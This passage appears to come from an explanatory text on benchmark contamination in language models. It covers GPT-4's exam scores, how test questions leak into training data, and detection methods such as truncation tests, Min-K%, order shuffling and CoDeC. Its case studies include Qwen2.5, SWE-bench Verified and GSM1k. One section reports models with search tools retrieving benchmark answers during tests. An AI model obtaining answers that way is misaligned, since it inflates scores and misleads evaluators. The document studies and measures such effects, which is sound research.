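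The check was too weak to find all the leaks, so the remaining questions weren't clean either. But a leaked question with changed names should help a model less than an exact copy, and the questions with exact matches apparently gave GPT-4 no advantage. The weakness of the check matters more if the matches came from reading passages that circulate without their questions, because the LSAT result would then show only that having read the passage before didn't help. The large share of flagged questions also shows that a recent edition of a practice exam can contain a lot of old material, so its publication date doesn't reliably show whether its questions are new.

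GPT-4's bar exam result is better evidence against memorisation. OpenAI's check found no matches between the exam and the training data. Narayanan and Kapoor were suspicious of most of the exam results, but they treat the bar exam as the one exception because OpenAI had help from the legal technology company Casetext and a Stanford centre for law and computing. They infer that these collaborators gave GPT-4 a fresh exam, though OpenAI published few details.

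GPT-4's results on new problems from LeetCode, a site where programmers practise for job interviews, contrast with its results on Codeforces. In *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* (2023), Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft, which had invested heavily in OpenAI, tested an early version of GPT-4 on 100 LeetCode problems, all from after 8 October 2022, more than a year after the cut-off. It solved 38% at the first attempt, about the same as the average human user of the site. Its success rate was 68% on easy problems, 40% on medium ones and 11% on hard ones.

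GPT-4 solved two thirds of the new easy problems on LeetCode but none of ten on Codeforces, probably because "easy" means different things on the two sites. Codeforces writes problems for competitions, where even an easy one may need a small new idea, while LeetCode's interview problems mostly call for a standard technique in a new setting. If so, GPT-4 could apply methods it knew to problems it hadn't met, but was poor at finding new methods. A model that only recalled answers would have failed on both sites. The LeetCode result fits template matching well, perhaps with some use of more general procedures.

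Harsha Nori and colleagues at Microsoft and OpenAI gave GPT-4 official practice questions for the American medical licensing exam, and it beat the passing score by more than 20 points. Many of the questions were behind a paywall, which, as Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledged, makes them less likely to have been in the training text. But a paywall is weaker protection than using questions published after the training text was collected, because paying customers can copy the questions.

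Exam questions may become public before their official publication date. *GPT-4 passes most of the 297 written Polish Board Certification Examinations* (2024) tested two versions of GPT-4 on specialist medical exams that the Polish authorities published in April 2023. The earlier version had training data up to September 2021, so it couldn't have trained on the published files. The later version had data up to December 2023, so it could have trained on them, but it was unlikely to have matched questions with answers because the answer keys were in separate compressed files that listed only question numbers and letters. A score from the earlier version is therefore better evidence against recall than a score from the later one. But doctors who had taken the exams may have discussed the questions online before the official release.

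### What "90th percentile" meant

Eric Martinez also challenged the bar exam result in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* (2024), for a reason unrelated to memorisation. He argued that OpenAI's percentile came from a comparison group that made GPT-4 look better. GPT-4's score is near the 90th percentile among people who take the exam in February, many of whom are retaking it after failing the previous July. Martinez put GPT-4 below the 70th percentile among July test-takers, a little above the 60th among first-time test-takers, and at about the 48th among those who passed.

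Half of the exam consists of essays, and GPT-4's estimated percentile on these was even lower, at about the 15th among those who passed. Martinez notes that GPT-4 was also far below the 90th percentile on other writing tests. It was at about the 54th on the GRE writing test and between the 8th and 22nd on an advanced school exam in English literature, and it did not reach a higher percentile than GPT-3.5 on either. He also questions how the graders marked the bar essays, though he reproduced the multiple-choice score.

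If Martinez is right, GPT-4 was a middling candidate among people who passed the exam, and OpenAI was wrong to call its percentile estimates "conservative". But GPT-4's answers are the same whichever group it is compared with, so a lower percentile is no evidence that it had memorised them. People who cite the re-estimate as proof of memorisation are confusing the criticism that OpenAI overstated GPT-4's percentile with the criticism that GPT-4 had memorised the answers.

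Narayanan and Kapoor go further and doubt that ranking a model's exam score against human scores is informative at all. They point out that professional exams give too much weight to subject knowledge, which is what language models are best at, and too little to skills that are harder to test. A lawyer's job, for example, involves more than answering bar exam questions. They would prefer studies of how well professionals work when using these tools. This objection concerns what people concluded from the scores, so it would apply even if GPT-4 had never seen any of the questions before.

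### Which scores memory explains

The claim that GPT-4 only memorised answers fits its Project Euler results best, because recall is the only plausible source of most of them. It also fits much of GPT-4's success on Codeforces problems from before September 2021. OpenAI advertised neither result. It measured GPT-4's Codeforces rating on recent contests, so memory didn't inflate the rating, which was very low as a result.

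The claim that GPT-4 memorised the answers doesn't fit the LeetCode problems from after the cut-off, and it fits the bar exam and the paywalled medical questions poorly. GPT-4 could have recalled these answers only if the questions had entered its training text without being publicly available or being detected by OpenAI's check. That is possible for some questions, but it is unlikely to explain the results on whole exams.

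For most of the other exams, the evidence is inconclusive. Narayanan and Kapoor knew of no clean way to sort those exams' questions by date, so nobody could repeat the Codeforces comparison with them. OpenAI's check can easily miss leaked questions, so its low counts are weak evidence. The LSAT result suggests that leaks made little difference, but it covers only one exam.

A model that hasn't memorised the answers may still be matching templates. Narayanan and Kapoor observe that bar exam questions resemble each other more than they resemble a lawyer's work, so a model trained on thousands of old questions may need only shallow reasoning to answer a new one. A new exam can't rule this out, because its writers make it resemble earlier ones. Testing for template matching requires questions that look familiar but have different answers.

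## How test questions leak into training, and how leaks are found

Contamination is the presence of benchmark questions, answers or near-copies in a model's training data. OpenAI's 2023 check for it could miss altered questions, and only OpenAI could run it. Most newer methods need only the finished model, but many of them also work best on exact copies, and a test can leak in other forms.

### How questions get in

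The simplest leak occurs when a developer gathering training text from the web collects a benchmark's own files. Benchmark makers usually publish their questions and answers on GitHub or on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (Reddy M and Karmakar, 2026) also lists blog posts, teaching materials and written-up solutions as sources, and these may reword a question but keep its structure. A developer who deletes every exact copy will still leave reworded and translated questions in the training text.

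Developers also train models on text that other models wrote. Lan, Cao and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Illusion of Reasoning* that such text can closely resemble benchmark questions. If the model that wrote the text had memorised a question, it may have included a version of it without anyone noticing.

Fine-tuning, or further training, on problems that resemble the test is harder to classify. The benchmarks GSM8K (school word problems) and MATH (competition problems) both come with separate training problems for this purpose, and the developers of two specialised models, Qwen2.5-Math and DeepSeek-Math, reported using them. This is like practising on past exam papers. It isn't cheating, but the model may learn the test's conventions as well as the mathematics. *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues, 2025) gives the example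 of a mathematician who has solved every past olympiad problem. She knows that every assumption in a new problem will be needed and that the statement she has to prove will be true, neither of which she could count on in research.

A model with a search tool can also find the answers during the test. Researchers at Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, reported in *Search-Time Data Contamination* (2025) that models with search found the answers on Hugging Face for about 3% of the questions in three popular benchmarks. A training cut-off doesn't prevent this, because the answers only have to be online on the day of the test. But these leaks are easier to find and prevent than other kinds, since testers can read the log of pages the model opened, block particular sites, or switch search off.

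### Accident or fraud

A leak can make a score misleading even if nobody intended it. It is fraud only if a developer knowingly trains a model on the test, or lets it look up the answers, and then presents the score as fair. Training on a test openly isn't fraud. Rylan Schaeffer's *Pretraining on the Test Set Is All You Need* (2023), a satire, reported perfect benchmark scores for a tiny model and disclosed the method in its title.

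Deliberate contamination would be easy. In *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (2023), Shuo Yang and colleagues trained a fairly small model on reworded test questions, and it matched GPT-4's scores on several benchmarks. Lan and colleagues simulated a dishonest developer by training models on six rewordings of each question. These experiments show that cheating could work, but not that any company has done it. When a rumour spread in April 2025 that Meta had trained its Llama 4 models on test sets, the company denied it. Settling such a dispute would take training records or a witness. Tests on the finished model can't do it, because a copied question leaves the same traces whether an employee or a web crawler added it to the training data.

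### Searching for copies

The usual way to search training text is to count n-grams, which are runs of $n$ words in a row. For a question $q$ and a training text $T$, the overlap is

$$\text{overlap}(q) = \frac{|G_n(q) \cap G_n(T)|}{|G_n(q)|}$$

where $G_n$ is the set of n-grams in a text. The searcher picks a threshold and treats every question above it as leaked. With runs of eight words, a 20-word question has 13 n-grams. Changing only the 7th and 14th words breaks all of them, so the overlap drops to zero even though 90% of the words are the same.

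This method requires the training text, which developers of leading models rarely share, so outsiders sometimes search the web instead. Reddy M and Karmakar did this for 513 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark that covers 57 subjects. They flagged a question if the top five search results contained more than 30% of its eight-word sequences and the exact text of the right answer. They flagged 13.8% of the questions overall. The rate for philosophy was 66.7%, but the sample had only nine philosophy questions. The search shows that a developer could have collected a flagged question, but not whether anyone did. It also misses copies outside the top five results.

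### Asking for the missing part

Someone who knows a subject well can work out the right answer to a multiple-choice question, but not usually the exact wording of a wrong one. Chunyuan Deng and colleagues based a test on this in *Investigating Data Contamination in Modern Benchmarks for Large Language Models* (2024). The tester hides one wrong option, tells the model which option is right, and asks it to fill in the hidden text. The tester only needs to be able to chat with the model.

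When Reddy M and Karmakar tried this test on their MMLU questions, five of the six models reproduced between 13% and 21% of the hidden options exactly. They put the chance of doing this by luck at about zero, which is too low because some wrong options are easy to infer from the others. For example, if the visible options are "True, True", "True, False" and "False, True", the hidden one is "False, False". Their headline figure, that 72.5% of the questions showed signs of memorisation, is much weaker evidence. It includes every case in which a model produced half the words of a hidden option or filled in a single word missing from the question, which a fluent reader can often do with a text they have never seen. Testing the models on new questions of the same kind would have shown how often they succeed without a leak.

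Another test gives the model the first part of a question, say 60%, and counts how often it writes the rest word for word. This also requires only the model's output and is easy to repeat on new questions, but it counts only exact matches. Lan and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-Math the first 40% of problems from MATH, which it had trained on, and let it try each one 16 times. It reached the right answer for 38.6% of the problems in their original wording, but for only 19.1% after rewording. A model trained on a reworded copy could therefore look much less contaminated than it is.

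### Qwen2.5 and the random rewards

The truncation test helped to explain a strange result from 2025. Reinforcement learning improved the mathematics scores of Qwen2.5, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, even when the rewards didn't depend on whether the answers were right. Random rewards, for example, raised its score on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from MATH. If random rewards could improve reasoning, researchers would have to question much of what they believed about training reasoning models. But the same training did little for Meta's Llama.

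Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, suspected a leak. They gave the models the first 60% of problems from several benchmarks and counted exact completions:

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AMC (83 problems) | 42.2% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 (30 problems) | 20.0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 (30 problems) | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 version (100 problems) | 0% | 0% |
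| Minerva Math (272 problems) | 0.4% | 0% |

AMC and AIME are American mathematics competitions. Qwen2.5 came out in September 2024, so AIME 2025 and this version of LiveMathBench were new to it. Minerva Math is older than Qwen2.5, but there is almost no sign that the model memorised it, so a benchmark's age alone doesn't show that it has leaked.

Qwen2.5-Math could also answer questions when given only part of them. Given 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it answered 53.6% correctly, compared with 2.4% for Llama. On LiveMathBench, Qwen2.5-Math scored 2.0% and Llama 1.0%. A related Qwen model, given only "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", completed the question as one about $2^{24}$ being a perfect $n$th power, then correctly explained why the answer is 7. Mathematical skill could not have supplied the rest of that question, so the model must have stored it.

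Wu and colleagues then repeated the reinforcement learning on newly generated arithmetic problems, which can't have been in any model's training data. Rewarding accurate answers steadily improved Qwen2.5-Math until it surpassed the best of 16 attempts by the original model. Random rewards brought no reliable improvement, and rewarding wrong answers quickly ruined its performance. Wu and colleagues conclude that on MATH-500 the random rewards had only helped the model retrieve solutions it had already memorised.

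Wu and colleagues attribute this effect of random rewards to a limit in the training method, which discourages updates from changing a token's probability by more than 20% of its current value. Random rewards mostly cancel out within this range, but if the probability moves outside it, the method tends to push it back. A token with a probability of 0.85 has an upper limit of 0.85 × 1.2 = 1.02, which no probability can reach, so the method never pushes its probability back down but does push it back up after a large fall. Over many updates, likely tokens become even likelier, including the tokens of a memorised solution.

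This mechanism would strengthen any confident habit, not only memorised text. Rulin Shao and colleagues, who had reported the effect of random rewards in *Spurious Rewards* (2025), attributed it to Qwen's habit of writing computer code as it reasons. Generated arithmetic isn't an ideal control for deciding between memorisation and this coding habit, because long sums with decimal answers are quite unlike competition problems. New competition problems would have been a closer match. The Qwen base models also did much worse when Wu and colleagues put the questions in a chat format, which they hadn't been trained on, and much of the gain from reinforcement learning only made up for that loss.

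The leak is hard to doubt, so Qwen2.5's gains on MATH-500 are poor evidence that random rewards teach reasoning. Qwen2.5 may still be able to do mathematics, since Wu and colleagues found that it also did better than Llama on the new arithmetic problems.

### Reading the model's probabilities

A model tends to give a higher probability to text that it has trained on, but it also gives a high probability to any text that is easy to predict. Weijia Shi and colleagues tried to separate the two in *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models* (2023) by looking only at the most surprising tokens. Their Min-K% score is

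$$\text{Min-K\%}(x) = \frac{1}{|E|} \sum_{x_i \in E} \log p(x_i \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{i-1})$$

where $E$ contains the K% of tokens in the text $x$ that have the lowest probabilities. An unfamiliar text usually has a few words that the model didn't expect. Suppose K is 20 and a text has ten tokens, so that only the two least likely ones count. If their probabilities are 0.01 and 0.04, the score is about −3.9. If the model has trained on the text and gives them 0.3 and 0.5, the score is about −0.9. The tester needs access to token probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide, and has to decide which scores are high enough to be suspicious. The right threshold differs between models and kinds of text.

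Min-K% is a membership test, a method for detecting whether a particular text was in the training data. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Michael Duan and colleagues, 2024) found that such tests hardly did better than guessing in most settings. According to the paper, one reason is that models are trained on an enormous amount of text, usually with only a few passes over each passage, so one passage leaves little trace. Another is that "unseen" texts often share long phrases with the training data. Some earlier successes had come from comparing older training texts with newer unseen ones, so the tests may only have been detecting a text's age.

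A whole benchmark gives the tester more to work with, because weak traces from hundreds of questions add up. Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023), in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*, use the order of the questions. If the order is arbitrary, a model that has never met the benchmark has no reason to prefer the published order to any other. A model that trained on the published file may have learned which question follows which. The tester joins the questions into one long text, measures its probability, then shuffles the questions and measures again. After $m$ shuffles, of which $k$ were more probable than the published order, the p-value is

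$$\hat{p} = \frac{k + 1}{m + 1}$$

If the published order beats all of 99 shuffles, $\hat{p}$ is 0.01, so this would happen only once in a hundred times if there had been no leak. Very small p-values would take a huge number of shuffles. Oren and colleagues therefore also split the benchmark into about 50 blocks and compute for each block

$$s_i = \log p(\text{published order}) - \text{mean} \log p(\text{shuffled orders})$$

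They then use a t-test to check whether the average of the $s_i$ is above zero.

To check the method, they trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on Wikipedia text mixed with ten test sets, each included between 1 and 100 times. The method detected all the sets that appeared at least ten times, and sometimes one that appeared only twice. It found little sign of widespread leaks in four public models.

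Unlike most of the others, this test limits the rate of false alarms. But it works only if the order of the questions is arbitrary. If the makers sorted them by topic or difficulty, a model might assign that order a higher probability without having trained on it. The test also needs token probabilities, and it misses leaks in which the model trained on the questions one at a time or in a different order. A negative result is therefore much weaker evidence of no leak than a positive result is of a leak.

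Zawalski and colleagues measure something else, which is whether a model still has anything to learn from a benchmark. Their method is called CoDeC, short for "Contamination Detection via Context". The tester first measures the average log-probability of the tokens in a question, then puts another question from the same benchmark in front of it and measures again. An unfamiliar benchmark usually becomes easier to predict after an example. If the model already knows the benchmark, the example adds little and may interfere with the memorised wording. The score is the share of questions that become less probable:

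$$S = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[\Delta(x_i) < 0]$$

Here $\Delta(x_i)$ is the log-probability with the example minus the log-probability without it, and $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the condition is true and 0 otherwise. If 85 out of 100 questions become less probable, the score is 85%. Zawalski and colleagues treat any score above 80% as a warning sign.

When one training dataset and one unseen dataset were picked at random, CoDeC gave the training dataset the higher score 99.9% of the time, compared with 78.5% for Min-K% and 50% for guessing. Some of this success could come from other differences between the two groups, since the unseen datasets were newer and included recent benchmarks and news. But a better-controlled experiment also supports the method. When the researchers trained four models further on chosen datasets, CoDeC's scores rose above 90% in every case.

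Even so, a high CoDeC score doesn't prove that the test questions were in the training data. After a model was trained on part of MMLU, its CoDeC score was also high on MMLU questions it hadn't been trained on. CoDeC detects familiarity with a kind of question, so it can't distinguish a leaked test from legitimate use of the benchmark's training problems. Very varied datasets can also score up to about 60% without any leak, because seeing one question does little to help the model predict the next.

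In *Structural Chain-of-Thought*, Senatorov, Vafin and colleagues (2026) ran CoDeC on five small models. The scores on MATH ranged from 14.9% to 70.8%, and they concluded that models could solve much of the test by recall. But CoDeC doesn't measure whether a model can recall an answer, and none of the scores reached the 80% mark. They also made a version of GSM8K in which the signs for plus, minus, times and divide have new meanings, and all its scores were 0%. That may only reflect the new format. Each altered problem defines the signs, so an example would make the next problem easier to predict even for a model that had memorised the originals.

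### Cutting off the chain of thought

Lan and colleagues designed their method to detect leaked questions that have been reworded. They reasoned that a model needs a chain of thought to work out an answer but should be able to give a memorised one at once. They therefore make the model answer immediately, either by starting its reply with the words that introduce a final answer or by instructing it to write only the answer.

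Some models can do a fair amount of mathematics without writing anything down, so, as a control, another model rewrites each question with a new story and new numbers but the same steps. In one question, Jack has a 12-inch stack of six books, with 80 pages to the inch, and the answer is 160 pages per book. In the rewritten version, Emily has a 15-inch stack of five notebooks, with 90 pages to the inch, and the answer is 270. If the model being tested does significantly better on the originals, it has probably memorised some of the answers.

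The size of the gap isn't enough, because a small one could be luck. A significance test gives a p-value, and for $p$ below about 0.37 this is converted into a "contamination confidence" $C$:

$$B = \frac{1}{-e\,p \ln p}, \qquad C = \frac{B}{B + 1}$$

With $p = 0.01$, $B$ is about 8 and $C$ is 0.89. With no sign of a leak, $C$ is 0.5. The name is a little misleading, because $B$ is the strongest support such a p-value could give for a leak, and the formula assumes that a leak was as likely as not beforehand.

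Without reasoning, Qwen2.5-Math correctly answered 49.3% of problems from MATH that it had trained on. Its score fell to 43.1% when the problems were reworded and to 31.3% when their numbers were changed, so the leak was still visible after rewording. On school problems published after the model's training, there was no significant gap between the original and changed numbers. This check is important because published problems might simply use numbers that are easier to calculate with.

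Without reasoning, GPT-4o solved 38.0% of MATH-500 and 32.9% of the altered problems, which gives a confidence of 0.98. The newer GPT-5.1 solved 39.6% and 37.6%, which gives a confidence of only 0.55. Lan and colleagues rightly decline to draw conclusions about GPT-5.1's training data from this result. The method can't detect a leak if the model needs its chain of thought to use what it has stored. It also depends on commercial models following the instruction not to reason, and so far the altered questions exist only for problems with numbers in them.

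### SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified became the standard test of whether models can repair software. Its 500 tasks come from real problems that users reported in open-source Python projects. The model receives the report and the code as it was before the repair, then writes its own repair, which hidden tests check. OpenAI released this version in August 2024, after software engineers removed faulty tasks from a larger set. The projects and their repairs are public, so leaks were always likely.

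In February 2026 OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified. Its explanation, *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), reports evidence that models had been exposed to the benchmark in training, as well as an audit of the hidden tests.

To check whether tasks had leaked into training, OpenAI used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each one. GPT-5 had the official repair and 15 turns to draw out details of the task. Claude reproduced a programmer's comment from the changed code word for word. Gemini reproduced details of the report and the repair from just a task's identification number. Given part of a report about a missing username, GPT-5.2 produced the exact new condition from the repair, which also covered a missing password that the hint hadn't mentioned. OpenAI used another model to check that GPT-5 hadn't disclosed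 too much. It published only examples, not the share of tasks each model had memorised.

The audit covered 138 tasks that an earlier OpenAI model, o3, had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each one. They found serious faults in 59.4%, or 82 tasks:

| Fault | Share of the 138 tasks |
|---|---|
| The tests require details that the report doesn't mention, so they reject correct repairs | 35.5% |
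| The tests check for extra features that the report doesn't ask for | 18.8% |
| Other faults | 5.1% |

A correct repair would fail one set of tests, for example, unless it included a function called "get_annotation", a name that appears nowhere in the report.

These faults lower scores, while leaks raise them. If a model without inside knowledge failed all 82 faulty tasks and solved everything else, it would score 418 out of 500, or 83.6%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, so there was little room for improvement without inside knowledge. A model that has memorised the official repair, however, can pass an unfair test. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required an option called "edit_only", which the report didn't clearly ask for. GPT-5.2's chain of thought included the detail that the option had appeared in about version 4.1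 of the software.

Whether that should count as a leak is debatable. The model seems to have memorised the software's release notes, as an experienced programmer might have done. Such knowledge is useful at work, but it makes the score a bad guide to how well a model would repair code it had not seen.

Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, use the audit to argue that benchmark scores don't show general intelligence. They note that leading models scored only about 23% on a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, when it came out, though they acknowledge that its tasks are also harder. That comparison is out of date, since OpenAI later reported that the best score on the benchmark's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Some of this increase could reflect leaks, because those tasks are public too. However, OpenAI's February check found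 fewer and milder leaks in SWE-bench Pro, and no model reproduced a complete official repair.

### What a leak adds to a score

Estimates of how much leaks inflate scores vary. One of the larger ones for a commercial model is 21 percentage points, for GPT-4 on old Codeforces problems. For GPT-4o without a chain of thought, the gap between original and altered problems was 5 points on MATH-500 and 3 on GSM8K. Reddy M and Karmakar estimate a gain of 4 points on MMLU without measuring it. They multiplied the models' accuracy by the share of flagged questions and by a fixed factor of 0.4, so the estimate depends on that assumed factor. OpenAI says that models did better on SWE-bench tasks they had been exposed to, but doesn't say by how much.

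The inflation also depends on how the model answers. Qwen2.5-Math had trained on a set of GSM8K problems. Without a chain of thought, it solved 42.3% of the reworded versions and 33.2% of those with new numbers. With a full chain of thought, it solved 94.6% and 96.2%, so any recall of the original answers added nothing measurable to its score.

A detected leak therefore doesn't prove that the model recalled the answer. Most detection methods show only that the questions are familiar to the model. They don't measure counterfactual memorisation, which is how much worse the model would have done without the leak.

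Conversely, a clean result doesn't prove that nothing leaked. Landgrebe and Smith cite a review of 55 studies that found no detection method reliable for all kinds of leak and model. They are right that one can rarely rule out contamination, but it doesn't follow that test data in training explains high benchmark scores in general, as they go on to claim. Qwen2.5-Math scored 96.2% on problems whose numbers had just been changed, so the answers can't all have come from memory, though it could still have been filling new numbers into familiar solutions.

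## Rewriting familiar problems

Testers can detect recall by giving a familiar problem new numbers, and template matching by giving it a new rule, as in the baker problem. They can also write an entirely new problem of the same type. If a model does much better on the old problems than on equally hard new ones, its score on the old ones depends partly on having seen them before.

### New problems of the same type

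In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) wrote a matching test, GSM1k, to find out how far scores on GSM8K depended on its particular questions. Annotators at Scale AI read three GSM8K problems at a time and wrote new ones with the same number of steps, without help from a language model. Other annotators then solved each problem without knowing the intended answer, and the team discarded any problem where the two answers differed. Of 2,108 problems, 1,205 remained after the checks and a final selection to make the answers similar in size to GSM8K's.

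The new problems seem to match the old ones well. When 19 people tried to pick out the one new problem in a group of five, they were right 21.8% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.4 new problems or 4.1 old ones. Two older models whose training text predates GSM8K also did about equally well on both sets.

The worst-affected models scored about 8 percentage points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K. Nearly all of Microsoft's Phi models and those of the French company Mistral did worse on the new problems. The leading GPT, Claude and Gemini models lost little or nothing. For a model that gets 80% right, chance gives the difference between the two scores a standard error of about 1.6 points, so a gap of 2 points in one model could easily be due to chance. Chance is unlikely to explain a gap of 8 points, or the same pattern throughout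 a family of models.

Even the models with large gaps could solve new problems. Phi-2 scored 6 points lower on GSM1k but still got more than half of the problems right. Memorisation, or something like it, had inflated its original score but didn't account for most of it.

If leaked questions caused the gaps, models with larger gaps should also assign higher probability to the text of GSM8K. Zhang and colleagues calculated the average log-probability per character that each model gave the GSM8K test questions, and found a rank correlation of 0.36 with the gap. (Their abstract gives 0.36 as the square of the correlation, which would make the correlation 0.6.) Some models clearly did not fit this pattern. The models that gave GSM8K the highest and lowest probabilities were two versions of the same Mistral model, with similar gaps. The Llemma models had trained on a few GSM8K questions and gave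 the test a high probability, yet had almost no gap. Zhang and colleagues suggest that some developers may have collected training problems that resemble the benchmark, or picked the version of a model that scored best on it, either of which could raise the GSM8K score without leaked questions.

The small gaps of the strongest models don't show that they had memorised less. Suppose a model can solve a share $g$ of the questions unaided and has also stored the answers to a random share $m$ of the old ones. Then

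$$\text{gap} = \underbrace{m + (1-m)g}_{\text{old test}} - \underbrace{g}_{\text{new test}} = m(1-g)$$

Memorised answers help only with questions that the model would otherwise get wrong. A model that can solve 95% of the questions unaided gains just 2 points from storing 40% of the answers, while one that can solve 55% gains more than 5 points from storing 13%. This fits the results for the Mistral family, where only the largest model had no gap. As Zhang and colleagues point out, the company is unlikely to have kept GSM8K out of the training data for that model alone. The same arithmetic means that memory can't account for much of the strongest models' scores on these problems, however many questions had leaked.

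### New names and numbers

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues at Apple (2024) turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates with blanks for the names and numbers. They filled in each template 50 times to make 50 versions of a 100-question test, and tested 25 models on all of them. Most models did worse on average than on the original questions, though the drop was negligible for GPT-4o. Changing the numbers had more effect than changing the names. Scores also varied between versions, with the best and worst more than 12 points apart for one model and about 15 for another. Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models were matching patterns and not reasoning formally, and added that one wouldn't expect such variation from a schoolchild who understood the mathematics.

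Desi Ivanova, Ilija Ilievski and Momchil Konstantinov objected to the statistics in *Towards More Rigorous Evaluations of Language Models* (2025). Some variation is inevitable on a test of 100 questions. If a model has an 80% chance of getting each question right, the standard deviation of its score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{100}} = 0.04$$

or 4 points. With 50 such tests, the best and worst scores will typically be about 18 points apart, which is more than the gaps in the Apple study. A schoolchild who reliably got 80% right would vary just as much.

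The lower averages are harder to dismiss, because 21 of the 25 models did better on the original questions than on the typical rewritten version. But the 21 results aren't independent, because all the models were tested on the same 100 original questions. If those questions had unusually easy numbers, every model would score higher on them. Ivanova and colleagues note that the templates allow larger numbers than some of the originals used. Mirzadeh and colleagues reply that the models can still do the arithmetic reliably. A leak would also explain the pattern, and the study's results don't show which explanation is right.

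A better way to detect recall is to change a problem and check whether the model still gives the old answer. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) did this in *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* with three fairly small models trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1. They took GSM8K problems that a model could answer without a chain of thought in at least one of ten attempts, then changed one number. For the English problems, the models gave the old answer in 27–32% of cases when they had to answer at once, and in 16–25% when they could write a chain of thought.

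These figures are upper limits, because about a tenth of the edits happened to leave the answer unchanged. The models also had ten attempts at each question. If one old answer among the ten was enough to count, a 3.5% chance of giving it on each attempt would produce a figure of 30%. When Liu and colleagues reworded the problems and kept the numbers, the models still solved 70–86% of them without a chain of thought and nearly all of them with one. So these models probably recall some answers, mainly when they answer without a chain of thought, but recall doesn't explain most of what they can do.

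### A detail that doesn't matter

The best-known part of the Apple study adds a clause that doesn't affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". He has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 kiwis. OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 8B subtracted the five small ones and answered 185.

Every model that Mirzadeh and colleagues tested did worse with such irrelevant clauses, and the accuracy of Phi-3-mini fell by more than 65%, too large a drop to be sampling noise. First seeing eight worked solutions to the same problem, with different numbers and no extra clause, made little difference to most models. One would expect these results if the models were matching templates. In school problems, a phrase like "but five of them" usually signals a subtraction, and the models subtracted the smaller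 kiwis even though their size didn't affect the count.

Adding a clause also makes a problem longer, which might by itself cause mistakes. *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (2026) controlled for this by padding problems with harmless text. Accuracy changed by 0.4 percentage points when the models answered directly and by 1.6 points when they wrote out their reasoning. The paper also uses a filler version of each irrelevant clause, which contains the same number in a context that suggests no calculation. If a model solves the problem with the filler but not with the original clause, the cause must be how it interprets the clause, since the length and the digits are the same.

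Newer models still have the weakness. Akimitsu (2026), in *Wrong and More Confident*, gave 38 models 60 graduate-level economics problems, with and without an irrelevant passage of about 37 words. He has never published the problems, so they are unlikely to be in the models' training data. The passage lowered average accuracy from 58.7% to 46.4%, and 37 of the 38 models did worse with it. Models that reason by default lost about as much accuracy as models that can't reason. The experiment didn't test a harmless passage of the same length, so the added length could account for some of the loss.

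These problems were private, so recalled answers can't explain the drop. The models more likely used a shortcut. They may be relying on the fact that exam writers rarely include anything useless, much as the olympiad mathematician counts on every assumption being needed.

### "None of the other answers"

In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), Suhana Bedi and colleagues made a different small change to 100 multiple-choice questions from a medical exam benchmark, replacing the right option with "None of the other answers". A clinician reviewed the changed questions and kept the 68 for which this was clearly the correct answer. A model can no longer pick the original answer because it memorised it or because that answer often appears alongside the symptoms in medical text. It has to work out that all the remaining options are wrong.

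All six models did worse on the rewritten problems. DeepSeek-R1's score fell by about 9 percentage points, which is only six questions, and OpenAI's o3-mini's fell by 16. Llama 3.3 70B's fell by 38, to about half its original score. The two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, had the smallest drops, which suggests that a chain of thought helps when a model doesn't recognise a problem.

However, the new version of the question is also harder. A doctor can pick the best of several treatments by knowing only that it is better than the rest, but to reject them all she has to be sure about each. Thomas Haladyna and colleagues' 2002 review of research on multiple-choice tests reported that students also find such questions harder. And "none of the above" is often a filler option in real exams, so a model may have learned to avoid it. The size of the drop therefore doesn't measure the share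 of answers that a model had memorised. The result still matters for medicine whatever its cause, because a doctor needs to notice when none of the obvious answers fits.

### Adding in base 9

The changes so far left the method of solution intact. In *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues changed the method too, by altering a background rule in each of 11 kinds of task that models do well. In one they swapped the starting places of the knights and bishops in chess, and in another they asked for sums in an unusual number base.

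Their example of a sum is 27 + 62. In base 10 this is 89. In base 9 the digits run from 0 to 8, and the second digit from the right counts nines instead of tens. Adding column by column:

1. In the units column, 7 + 2 is nine, which is one nine and no units. Write 0 and carry 1.
2. In the next column, 2 + 6 + 1 is again nine. Write 0 and carry 1.
3. The carried 1 goes in a new column, so the answer is 100.

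Converting to base 10 gives the same result. In base 9, 27 means 2 × 9 + 7 = 25 and 62 means 6 × 9 + 2 = 56. Their sum is 81, or 9 × 9, which is 100 in base 9.

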